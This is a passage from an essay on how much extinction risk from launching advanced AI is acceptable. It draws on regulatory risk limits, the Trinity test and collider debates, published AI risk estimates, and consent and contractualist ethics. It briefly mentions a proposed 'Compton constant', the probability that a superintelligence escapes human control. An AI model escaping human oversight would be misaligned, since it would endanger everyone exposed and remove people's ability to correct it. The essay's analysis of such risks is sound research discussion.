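Finally, a temporary halt might never end. The clearest example is the moratorium on commercial whaling, which the International Whaling Commission adopted in 1982 and promised to review by 1990. In 1994, the commission accepted a scientific method for setting safe catches, but this didn't lift the ban. Its members never agreed on the inspection rules that were supposed to go with the method, and many of them had come to oppose whaling altogether. The moratorium is still in force, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

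A permanent halt to advanced AI could mean losing most of what humanity might have achieved. The earlier model of humanity's survival can be used to estimate how large a chance of a permanent halt people should tolerate. The estimates here use a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and safety progress of 10 percent a year, and count a permanent halt as a total loss. If launching today carries a 50 percent risk, a delay of the best length is worthwhile as long as the chance of never launching is below about 47 percent. That limit falls to 7 percent if the risk of launching today is 10 percent, and to 2.5 percent if the risk is 5 percent. These limits are too strict for anyone who thinks a world without superintelligence would still be a good one. Even so, people who put the danger from AI at a few percent have reason to care a great deal about how a halt would end.

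Governments could write an expiry date into the agreement, so that the halt lapses unless they vote to renew it. This would make a permanent halt less likely, but Finke worries that developers will use a fixed term to prepare for its end. If the limits instead began to rise on that date in small, published steps, developers would have less to prepare for.

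## How small the remaining risk would have to be

However long people wait, some danger will remain when advanced AI is launched, and somebody will have to decide whether it is small enough. Regulators of dangerous industries routinely make such decisions. Physicists have had to make them about risks to the whole world, before the first nuclear explosion and again when they built powerful particle colliders.

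### How regulators set limits

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, sorts risks of death into three bands. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a member of the public should not face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year from an activity imposed on them for the good of society. HSE considers a higher risk unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. Below 1 in a million a year, a risk is "broadly acceptable", and HSE doesn't usually ask for more precautions. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying is already about 1 in 100 each year, so one more chance in a million makes little difference. Risktec, a consultancy, reports that hazardous industries in other countries generally use the same limits.

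Between the two limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of chemical sites, explains the test. The operator lists every further measure it could take, and must take each one unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In 2008, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million, and the guidance mentions a suggestion that operators close to the upper limit should spend up to ten times the benefit. Under that suggestion, such an operator would have to install a £5 million safety valve expected to save one life, even though the valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

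Limits on individual risk do not work well for a danger that would kill everyone at once, because each person's risk of death is then the same as the risk of extinction. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would allow a 1 percent chance of extinction per century and an expected 820,000 deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion people.

Regulators therefore have a second kind of limit, which they draw as a curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many. HSE fixes one point on the curve: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The withdrawn guidance extends this with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times less likely. The limit is then

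F = 0.01/N.

For 500 deaths, that is 1 in 50,000 a year. For 8.2 billion, it is about 1 in 820 billion a year.

Some regulators want a steeper curve because they think one accident with a thousand deaths is worse than a thousand accidents with one death each. Dutch guidelines have used a slope of −2, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. If HSE's curve had that slope, the limit for 8.2 billion deaths would be about 7 × 10^−21 a year. In its guidance, HSE prefers to compare expected deaths (the probability of an accident multiplied by the number of deaths), because research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra weight.

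Nobody designed these curves for extinction risks. HSE applies its limit to large industrial sites, warns that it may not suit even a burst dam, and describes its figures as guidelines. The one fixed point comes from a political decision about industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that after improvements it was just tolerable. Extending that judgement from 50 deaths to 8.2 billion is a very long extrapolation, and a technology that might cure most diseases also offers larger benefits than a fuel depot.

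### Whether a bomb could burn the atmosphere

At a small meeting of physicists about atomic bombs in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the whole atmosphere might burn. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded they needed more experiments.

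Hans Bethe, who soon led the project's theoretical work, quickly calculated that such a fire was extremely unlikely. Teller and two colleagues set out the fuller argument only in a 1946 report, a year after the Trinity test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, and found that the loss was always larger, even with assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger. At the time of the test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Researchers at Oak Ridge did so in the 1950s and found that the danger was smaller than Teller's group had assumed.

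In a 1959 magazine article quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been above "approximately three in one million". She wrote that calculation put the chance slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

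It is doubtful that anyone ever calculated such a figure. The physicist Adrian Kent (2004), in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no probability at all. Bethe suggested to him, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up. In Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, an interview from 1991, Bethe calls the whole idea "absolute nonsense" and explains that Compton never saw the calculations that settled it. (The article's addendum gives the odds as one in three million, a common mistake that makes them nine times smaller.)

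The number may still be evidence of how much risk Compton would accept. He never publicly corrected it, so Kent infers that he did regard three in a million as about the most anyone should risk, even to get the bomb during a war with Nazi Germany. But Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to "run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind", which, read literally, would rule out accepting any risk.

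The project's own scientists and leaders accepted the risk. Most did so because they thought the physics ruled out a disaster, not because they had weighed a small chance of one against winning the war. Outsiders could not object because the project was secret even from most of Congress.

### What the collider physicists counted as safe

In 1999, some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a "killer strangelet". This is a hypothetical speck of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists examined the idea, one for Brookhaven and one connected with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Both thought on theoretical grounds that such a disaster was practically impossible, but they also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic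 rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

The CERN group used observations of stars to calculate that the risk was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, which they called "a safe and stringent upper bound". Tegmark and Bostrom later found the flaw in this analysis. Brookhaven's group calculated several limits from the survival of the Moon. Under their most cautious assumptions, the risk could have been as high as about 1 in 10,000, and they wrote that a result like this still left "a comfortable margin of error".

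Kent multiplied these figures by the six billion people then alive. The CERN group's limit allowed for 120 expected deaths. After he criticised the Brookhaven paper, a revised version omitted the reassuring phrases and refined the calculation, but its most cautious limit still allowed for 60,000. He asked whether the American government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. It surely would not have. And if society is averse to risk, as economists usually assume, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. The leader of CERN's panel called Kent's multiplication "absurd".

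Kent had the stronger argument in that exchange, though it was a narrow one. An upper bound is not an estimate, and he accepted that the true risk might well be zero. He objected that the physicists had presented the bounds as sufficient reassurance on their own. To judge such a claim, people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows.

He then proposed a stricter standard. British rules on nuclear waste allowed at most a 1 in a million yearly chance of events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Applied consistently, that standard would require a risk to six billion people to be below about 10^−15 a year. This is about a thousand times stricter than the extended HSE curve. Since both figures are extrapolated from British safety rules, a gap this large means that neither extrapolation is reliable to within a factor of a thousand.

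As with the bomb, physicists and administrators decided what was safe. As Kent understood it, the government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version of the Brookhaven group's paper, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the paper was revised. He wanted society to agree on how much risk was acceptable before anyone planned a risky experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment.

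### Whether extinction is worse than its death toll

In a world of 8.2 billion people, a one in a million chance of extinction amounts to 8,200 expected deaths. A 10 percent chance amounts to 820 million, roughly ten times as many people as died in the Second World War. The mathematician Timothy Gowers notes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical AI safety because the stakes are so high and he does not know how worried he should be.

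Many philosophers think the death toll leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. Bostrom once estimated, on fairly conservative assumptions, that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. If they count as much as people alive now, a one in a million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the present population. Kent concluded from a similar calculation that his limit should be ten million times stricter, at 10^−22 a year.

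On the other hand, people who are never born do not miss anything. On a person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people who die and to their hopes for the future, but it has no other victims. Kent counts future lives but admits it is hard to say who would be harmed by their absence.

Very large numbers also make the calculation impractical. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers a 10^−30 chance of ending civilisation, which he thinks is smaller than the chance of starting a global catastrophe by crossing a street. But Bostrom's largest estimates of the future population include people in other galaxies and simulated minds, and on some of these estimates even that chance would mean an expected loss of trillions of lives. Häggström sympathises with the longtermist view but now finds it "an impractical detour" in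 arguments about AI. This seems right when the risk is several percent, because hundreds of millions of expected deaths are reason enough for great caution. If the risk were one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight deaths, and the value of future generations could decide whether the risk was acceptable.

### Limits that people have proposed for AI

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell reasons that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, they should accept at most a 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion chance of extinction. A Shortform summary of one of his interviews also gives 1 in 100 million as a yearly limit.

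Russell's reasoning is simple, but his exact numbers are somewhat arbitrary. American regulators have long used a much looser benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core, 1 in 10,000 a year. If Russell had started there, the same steps would have given a limit of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year. But extinction would kill far more than a hundred times as many people as a meltdown, so his final step is lenient. His limit allows between 8 and 82 expected deaths a year, while the extended HSE curve allows one a century.

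The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a far higher risk. He coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept to continue developing AI, and set his own at 2 percent. As Häggström explains it, Aaronson thinks so many other things threaten humanity that the hope of AI saving people from them is worth that risk.

Aaronson has also estimated the risk at 2 percent, which is easy to confuse with the amount he would accept. In *On being wrong about AI*, he jokes that he used "a rigorous Bayesian methodology". He took the geometric mean of the 50 percent that his most worried friends would consider sane and the 0.1 percent that everyone else would. That comes to 2.2 percent, which would be slightly over his limit if anyone took the estimate and the limit seriously.

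Häggström refuses to name a figure. His own limit is far above 10^−30 but "way below" the present danger, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying a Faust parameter separately to each new model. If each release carried a 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98^n, which falls below one half at the 35th release. To keep the total risk at 2 percent over 35 releases, each could carry only about 0.06 percent. Several companies release models, so they would also have to agree on how to divide the total among themselves.

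William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, uses the Trinity nuclear test to think about how much risk is acceptable. He could imagine accepting the test as it was carried out, because the evidence of safety was overwhelming. He isn't sure how much risk would have been too much, but thinks 1 in 1,000 probably would have been.

The table puts these limits on the same scale, using today's population:

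| Limit | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Kent | 10^−15 a year | Fewer than 0.00001 a year |
| HSE curve, extended | About 10^−12 a year | 0.01 a year |
| Russell | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million a year | 8 to 82 a year |
| Compton, as Buck reported him | 3 in a million, once | 24,600 |
| Saunders, "likely" too high | 1 in 1,000, once | 8.2 million |
| Aaronson | 2% in total | 164 million |

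Most published estimates of the danger are higher than all of these limits. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent, 2.5 times Aaronson's limit. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports, with some scepticism, that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. A month later, the former Google DeepMind scientist Alex Turner put it at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). LeCun's estimate of below 0.01 percent would satisfy Aaronson and Saunders, but it is too imprecise to compare with Russell's lower limit.

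Russell concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Those multiples, applied to his limits, imply a present risk of about 0.1 percent a year. If the risk were 10 percent over a decade, or about 1 percent a year, AI would be one million to ten million times too dangerous by his standard.

### Whether a fixed limit makes sense

Nobody can measure the probability of extinction from AI the way insurers measure the probability of a house fire. Risk analysts multiply the probability of a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that "AI" is too vague a term to serve as the hazard, which is a problem even before anyone tries to measure a probability.

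A strict limit makes this difficulty worse. Testing to Russell's looser limit of 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million trials without a failure, and even a small chance that the safety argument is wrong would outweigh the result. Disagreement among experts has a similar effect. Someone who sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the pessimists are right about a 10 percent risk must already put the risk at 1 in 10,000, which is ten thousand times that limit. In practice, Russell's limit would probably amount to a ban for as long as any reasonable person remained worried.

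Häggström would reply that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that Max Tegmark and three of his students likewise want companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control. Putting this burden on the people who create the danger is reasonable. But when the evidence is this weak, whoever has the burden of proof will usually fail to meet it, so the choice of who bears it largely decides whether the system is released.

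Regulators take a more practical approach and require certain precautions and evidence as well as a number. HSE expects companies to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates show. Saunders ranks the possible evidence for AI safety from mathematical proof, which he thinks is out of reach, down to "vibes". A safety case backed by tests and broadly accepted by the scientific community ranks fairly high. He considers it unacceptably dangerous to patch a harmful behaviour without understanding its cause, because nobody then knows how many similar faults remain. An inspector could apply a rule like that even if people disagreed about the probability of doom.

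Another objection is that how much risk is acceptable depends on the benefits. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but one who was bleeding to death and needed to reach a hospital on the other side might accept a much higher risk. Saunders would prefer a limit that holds regardless of the benefits, but he doubts that anyone will understand AI well enough to show that a system meets it. He would therefore weigh benefits against costs, require a large margin (perhaps ten to one) to allow for mistakes, and have independent people check the analysis.

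The British system combines both approaches, with a ceiling on risk that normally applies whatever the benefits and a duty to keep reducing the risk below it. Without that duty, a company facing a 2 percent ceiling could stop safety work at 1.9 percent. At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million per life, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth about £135 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year. Many countries would use a lower value, but even a tenth of that sum would justify a very expensive delay.

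The hardest objection is that not building AI is dangerous too. Some physicists defended colliders with an "asteroid test", under which a human-made risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent estimated that natural risk at between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million a year. He found the test unconvincing, because an existing danger does not justify adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

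Kent's reply works for colliders, which do nothing about asteroids, but less well for AI, which might prevent pandemics or wars. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills a few people every year and saves many more. If AI would remove other dangers, people should compare the risk of launching it with the risk of the best alternative, which may be to launch it later. Aaronson's 2 percent equals about twenty years of background risk at 0.1 percent a year. That is too much to accept if a much shorter delay would remove most of the danger from AI.

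In the earlier model of humanity's survival, the answer depends strongly on these other dangers. With the same background risk and safety progress of 10 percent a year, it is best to launch when the launch risk has fallen to about 1 percent. (If only the lives of existing people count and the alternative is never to launch, the break-even risk is 97 percent.) Waiting until the launch risk is 1 in 100 million would be best only if the background risk were about 1 in a billion a year, the lower end of Kent's range for asteroids. So a limit as strict as Russell's makes sense mainly for people who think humanity has little else to fear, who expect AI not to help much with the other dangers, or who think those dangers have safer remedies. For asteroids, one such remedy is deflection. In 2022, NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

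## Whether anyone may accept a risk for everyone

A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient against her will imposes a risk on her, even if the odds are the same as they would be with her consent and the operation would probably do her good. Launching advanced AI would expose people who have refused the risk along with people who want to take it.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that a count of expected deaths leaves out who is doing what to whom. People take risks, run them or impose them, and it matters whether someone who hopes to get rich risks his own life or his neighbour's. Häggström makes a similar point with his example of a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge but at least asks the passengers. Häggström writes that Sam Altman has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking.

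### The consent argument

The simplest argument against such a launch has three premises:

1. Launching advanced AI would expose everyone on Earth to a serious risk of death.
2. Nobody may expose a person to a serious risk of death without that person's consent.
3. Some people do not consent.

It follows that nobody may launch advanced AI.

Even if safety research reduced the remaining risk to 1 percent, that would still be serious. It is slightly more than the average person's chance of dying from any cause in a year, and a hundred times the yearly limit that Britain's safety regulator normally sets for risks to the public.

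Some people clearly do not consent, since by the higher counts more than 130,000 have signed the 2025 statement against building superintelligence for now. David Hume's 1748 objection to tacit consent applies if a company claims that people consent by using its products or by continuing to live in a country that permits AI development. Hume argued that a man carried aboard a ship asleep does not accept the captain's authority by staying, because he can leave only by jumping into the sea. People would have even less choice about a launch, because they could not escape the risk by leaving.

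The rule against imposing serious risks without consent is the weak point, and it depends on the word "serious". Without that word, Hansson points out, you could forbid anyone to drive in your town because they might run you over, and your neighbour could forbid you to heat your house with coal. He calls the result a "society of stalemates", in which everyone blocks everyone else.

Restricting the rule to serious risks permits driving, because a typical driver's chance of killing any particular neighbour is minute. But people who base the rule on rights will find the restriction hard to explain. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a chance of violating someone's rights still violates them. A thief who takes a penny violates the owner's rights just as one who takes a fortune does, so a theory of rights has no natural minimum size of harm. Hansson argues that it has no natural minimum probability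 either, and that any minimum has to come from outside the theory. Still, a 1 percent risk would exceed almost any minimum. Hansson reports that it is hard to find anyone who would ignore a risk of death above 1 in 10,000.

Requiring everyone's consent would also amount to a permanent ban. If only one in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people refused to agree to a launch, that would still be 8,200 people. Häggström accepts this, but he also cites Hansson's view that agreement by less than everyone should not be called "informed consent", because it leaves individuals no way to opt out.

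Most people accept some exceptions to the need for consent, even for serious risks. Britain conscripted men to fight in the Second World War, and several percent of those who served died. Many people who would never let a company do this think the government was right, because losing the war would have been worse. If they are correct, something other than consent can sometimes justify imposing a serious risk.

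### What could take the place of consent

One candidate is hypothetical consent, which is what people would agree to if they chose impartially. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be. He thought they would pick the option with the least bad worst outcome, whereas the economist John Harsanyi thought they would pick the one with the best average outcome. By Harsanyi's rule, a launch with a 1 percent risk is far better than never launching, if it would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. By Rawls's rule, the two options are almost equally bad, since a child who dies of leukaemia next week is about as badly off as a child whom an AI kills next week.

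Hansson objects that nobody has shown that people with different attitudes to risk would reach agreement. If they agreed only because they all used the same rule, the justification would come from the rule. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected more bluntly that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a woman has refused a risk, a company can hardly justify imposing it on her by saying she would have agreed had she been more impartial.

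In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. Other people may override this right only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because drivers endanger each other but all get to use cars and roads.

As things stand, a launch with a 1 percent risk would fail Hansson's condition. A farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk on the staff of an AI company in San Francisco, and he has no guarantee of a share in the new treatments. An enforceable treaty that gave every country the treatments at cost would go some way towards meeting the condition. But risks and benefits can even out over thousands of car journeys, whereas a failed launch would leave no later opportunity to compensate anyone. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*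 considers compensation for routine risky activities, but compensation for a launch would have to come beforehand.

People who judge a risk only by adding up expected benefits can accept it without consent or an exchange. A 1 percent risk to 8.2 billion people comes to 82 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in 16 months. If a successful launch quickly ended most deaths from disease and old age, it would save more lives than that within a couple of years. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a similar conclusion, though it counts humanity's survival instead of individual lives. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity".

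The usual defence of adding up expected benefits is that it gives the best results in the long run. If compulsory seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because chance variations average out over many accidents. Hansson points out that they cannot average out over something like a nuclear war. The same is true of launching an advanced AI, since a failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

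Hansson also doubts that people should always choose the option with the fewest expected deaths. Suppose gas is leaking in a factory. The manager can send in the only repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas over 10,000 neighbours, who would each have a 0.1 percent chance. Releasing it means ten expected deaths instead of 0.9, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman. This objection is weaker against a launch, because everyone would face the same 1 percent risk, whereas the repairman faces a far higher risk than the neighbours.

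### Justifying a launch to each person

Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, is meant to protect individuals without giving each one a veto. Under this theory, an act is right only if people could justify it to everyone using principles that no individual could reasonably reject. Small complaints from many people do not add up to outweigh one person's large complaint, so a doctor should save one woman from a fatal illness before sparing any number of people a headache.

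The theory is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains the two main versions with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of two vaccines. The safe vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralysed. The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die.

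Frick defends the ex ante version, which compares each child's prospects before the vaccination. If a healthy life is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the safe vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the risky one 9.99. On this version, doctors should use the risky vaccine, and they can truthfully tell every family that it was the better choice for their child. The ex post version compares outcomes. Some child will almost certainly die if doctors use the risky vaccine, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a leg, so doctors should use the safe one.

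A launch with a 1 percent risk passes the ex ante test if the only alternative is never to launch. Even a healthy 20-year-old with 60 years ahead of her would gain in life expectancy from a 99 percent chance of 1,400 years. (She may of course care about other things than life expectancy.)

Ex post contractualists are stricter about the vaccine because the children's risks are independent, which makes some deaths almost certain. After a launch, however, either everyone would survive or everyone would die, and there is a 99 percent chance that nobody would have a complaint about dying. Without a launch, millions of people are certain to die in any year. Zameska argues in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that complaints that certainly belong to somebody should take priority over complaints that may belong to nobody. By that reasoning, ex post contractualists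 should favour the launch.

This is hard to believe, because the same priority, taken strictly, would let someone run a 1 percent risk of killing everybody to save one person from certain death. Ex post contractualists can avoid this result by refusing to discount unlikely deaths, but then they would have to forbid driving too. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, thinks contractualists generally face this choice, because many of their principles seem to be aggregation under a different name, and the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, looks for a middle way by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. On that view, people would have some complaint about a risky launch even if it succeeded.

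The ex ante version also has an odd result when people can wait. Suppose a year's delay would lower the launch risk from 1 to 0.9 percent and, for simplicity, that only one person would die during that year. She would lose almost everything by the delay, while everyone else would gain a tenth of a percentage point of safety. Because the ex ante version doesn't allow these small gains to be added up, her claim against the delay wins, even though they total 8.2 million expected lives.

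Her claim is also that strong only because people know who she is. Rüger's main objection to Frick's version is that such knowledge should not matter so much. He imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in boxes and will either shoot one of them dead or disfigure the other 25, which would lower the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If the boxes are glass and everyone can see that the person who would die is a hostage called Zeta, contractualists should save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, the expected value of each hostage's life is about 9.6 with the shooting and 9.5 with the disfigurement, so Frick's version favours letting the villain kill. In the AI case, a diagnosis could likewise strengthen the case for an early launch, even though the patient would have died at the same time without it.

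The tests give these verdicts on a launch with a 1 percent risk, if the alternative is never to launch:

| Test | Verdict | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's actual consent | Forbidden | A single refusal is enough |
| Hypothetical consent | Permitted by Harsanyi's rule, unclear by Rawls's | How impartial people would treat risk |
| Hansson's exchange of risks | Forbidden for now | Whether everyone gets a fair share |
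| Ex ante contractualism | Permitted | How much each person stands to gain |
| Ex post contractualism | Disputed | Whether unlikely deaths count in full |
| Expected benefits | Permitted | The size of the medical gains |

The tests that permit the launch are mostly based on how well people can expect to do, while those that forbid it are based on what people have agreed to or will get in return. More safety research could reduce the 1 percent risk, but it would not settle which of these matters more.

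### People who would have taken the gamble

In the consent argument, waiting is the default and needs nobody's permission. A woman with motor neurone disease who has perhaps three years to live might disagree. She would accept a 1 percent risk, or even 20 percent, for a good chance of a cure. If governments forbid the launch, she will probably die of her disease, and she did not consent to that either. Some healthy people would also accept the risk. One reader told Häggström that he "would absolutely accept 1%" and would think seriously about 20 percent. Häggström answered that companies should at least ask ordinary people for permission.

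This symmetry is a serious problem for the consent argument. Whether governments permit or forbid a launch, some people will face a danger they would have refused. If lack of consent were enough to make an option wrong, both options would be wrong, and the argument could not help anyone choose between them.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a company kills people if its launch goes wrong, whereas a company that waits only lets people die of disease. Philosophers call this the difference between doing and allowing harm. It explains why a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor for his organs, even to save five patients who will otherwise die.

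That answer works well for a company that simply holds back, but less clearly for a ban. A passer-by who doesn't help a drowning stranger allows a death, but restraining a willing rescuer is closer to killing, and governments that enforced a halt would be restraining rescuers.

Whether people may stop a rescue depends on what it would do to others. Police may stop an ambulance driver from taking a short cut through a crowd. A patient who needs a kidney has no complaint against the law that protects her neighbour's kidneys, even though the police use force to uphold it. Similarly, the woman with motor neurone disease has a strong claim to treatment, but not to treatment that risks the lives of people who have refused that risk. Her lack of consent to waiting therefore counts for less than their lack of consent to the launch.

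The difference between causing a death and allowing one still matters. Suppose that causing a death is ten times as bad. A 1 percent risk that a launch kills everyone then weighs as much as 820 million allowed deaths, or about 13 years of deaths at the present rate. That weighting could justify waiting a few years to make the launch safer, but not refusing forever if a launch really would prevent most of the deaths that would otherwise occur. Anyone who thinks that no number of lives saved can justify causing a death has to explain why governments may build motorways on which bystanders are sure to die.

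### Who gains from an early launch

People's interests conflict as well as their wishes. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and secure. To see how age matters, take three people whose chances of dying in the next year are 0.07 percent, 5 percent and 15 percent, roughly the rates for a healthy 20-year-old, an 80-year-old and a 90-year-old in a rich country. Assume that a successful launch immediately gives all of them the 20-year-old's death rate, and that a year of safety work removes a tenth of the launch risk. Their chances of being alive a year from now, with a successful launch behind them, are:

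| | 1% risk, launch today | 1% risk, wait a year | 50% risk, launch today | 50% risk, wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 50% | 55% |
| Aged 80 | 98.9% | 94.1% | 50% | 52% |
| Aged 90 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 50% | 47% |

At a 1 percent risk, the 20-year-old does slightly better to wait, while the two older people do much better if the launch happens today. At a 50 percent risk, everyone except the 90-year-old should wait a year.

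Bostrom argues that people whose lives are hard could rationally accept more risk than comfortable people, because they have less to lose and success would improve their lives more. He also reckons that the average person in a poor country has fewer years left in which to wait than the average person in a rich one, even though poor countries have younger populations.

Many philosophers hold prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom thinks this view favours launching advanced AI earlier, because the worse off have more to gain from the gamble and people who are old or ill cannot wait for better odds.

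The size of this effect, and even its direction, depends on who counts as worse off. The best date is earlier if people with few years left count as worse off, since the old then get extra weight, but it tends to be later if the worse off are those who have lived few years so far, since the young then get it. Bostrom rejects counting years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He does not think the child's claim is stronger just because she has lived fewer years. He finds it more plausible to count a person's whole lifespan. On that measure, people now around 80 in rich countries might be the worst off, because they were born too early to benefit much from future medicine and most will not live to be very old.

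Prioritarianism is a way of weighing people's interests, and it does not authorise anyone to gamble on their behalf. People also often misjudge what the old would want. In the study Bostrom cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, the people who would have made decisions for the patients systematically underestimated how reluctant they were to give up some of their remaining life for better health. The surviving patients were even more reluctant when asked again a year later. Someone who thinks the old have little to lose may be making the same mistake.

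The argument also assumes that the gains would reach the worse off. If rich countries got the treatments first, poor people would bear the full risk for a fraction of the benefit. The people who decide also have their own interests. Bostrom worries that officials who are neither very old nor very sick might keep postponing a launch, with each new group finding reasons to wait. Company leaders might hurry for profit or glory.

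### Children and people who are not yet born

About 30 percent of the world's people are under 18, and a four-year-old cannot consent to a risk of extinction. Parents make medical decisions for their children, but doctors and courts expect them to act in the child's interest. Parents may agree to dangerous heart surgery for a child who will soon die without it, but not for a healthy child who might develop heart disease at seventy, especially if surgeons are getting better every year. Most children are like the healthy child when it comes to the launch of advanced AI, because they have time to wait while researchers make it safer. Children with fatal illnesses have the opposite interest, and their parents might reasonably want the launch soon.

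Future generations raise a stranger problem, because the launch would affect whether they exist at all. If it succeeds, people born afterwards will have no complaint about the risk, because it is over and they benefited. If it kills everyone, nobody will be born to complain. So no future person will ever be able to say that the risk of extinction made her worse off. (She could complain about a launch that left humanity alive but permanently under the control of an AI or a dictator.)

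Some philosophers conclude that extinction wrongs no one except the people it kills or otherwise harms. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has argued on contractualist grounds that human extinction would not be wrong if it imposed nothing on the people alive at the time, for example if everyone freely chose not to have children. On this view, if all eight billion people now alive had really agreed to take the risk, they would have wronged nobody by taking it.

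Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, took the opposite view. He thought everyone refusing to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because so much happiness would never exist. Other philosophers stress that extinction would end projects that take many generations, such as science, or eliminate what may be the only beings in the universe able to act for moral reasons. If they are right, even a unanimous vote would not settle the matter, because the voters would be risking something that does not belong only to them.

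The two views can be combined. Scanlon meant his theory to cover what people owe to each other, and he accepted that other things matter too. So someone can believe that a failed launch would not wrong any unborn person and still count the loss of humanity's future as a strong reason against taking the risk.

### Asking humanity

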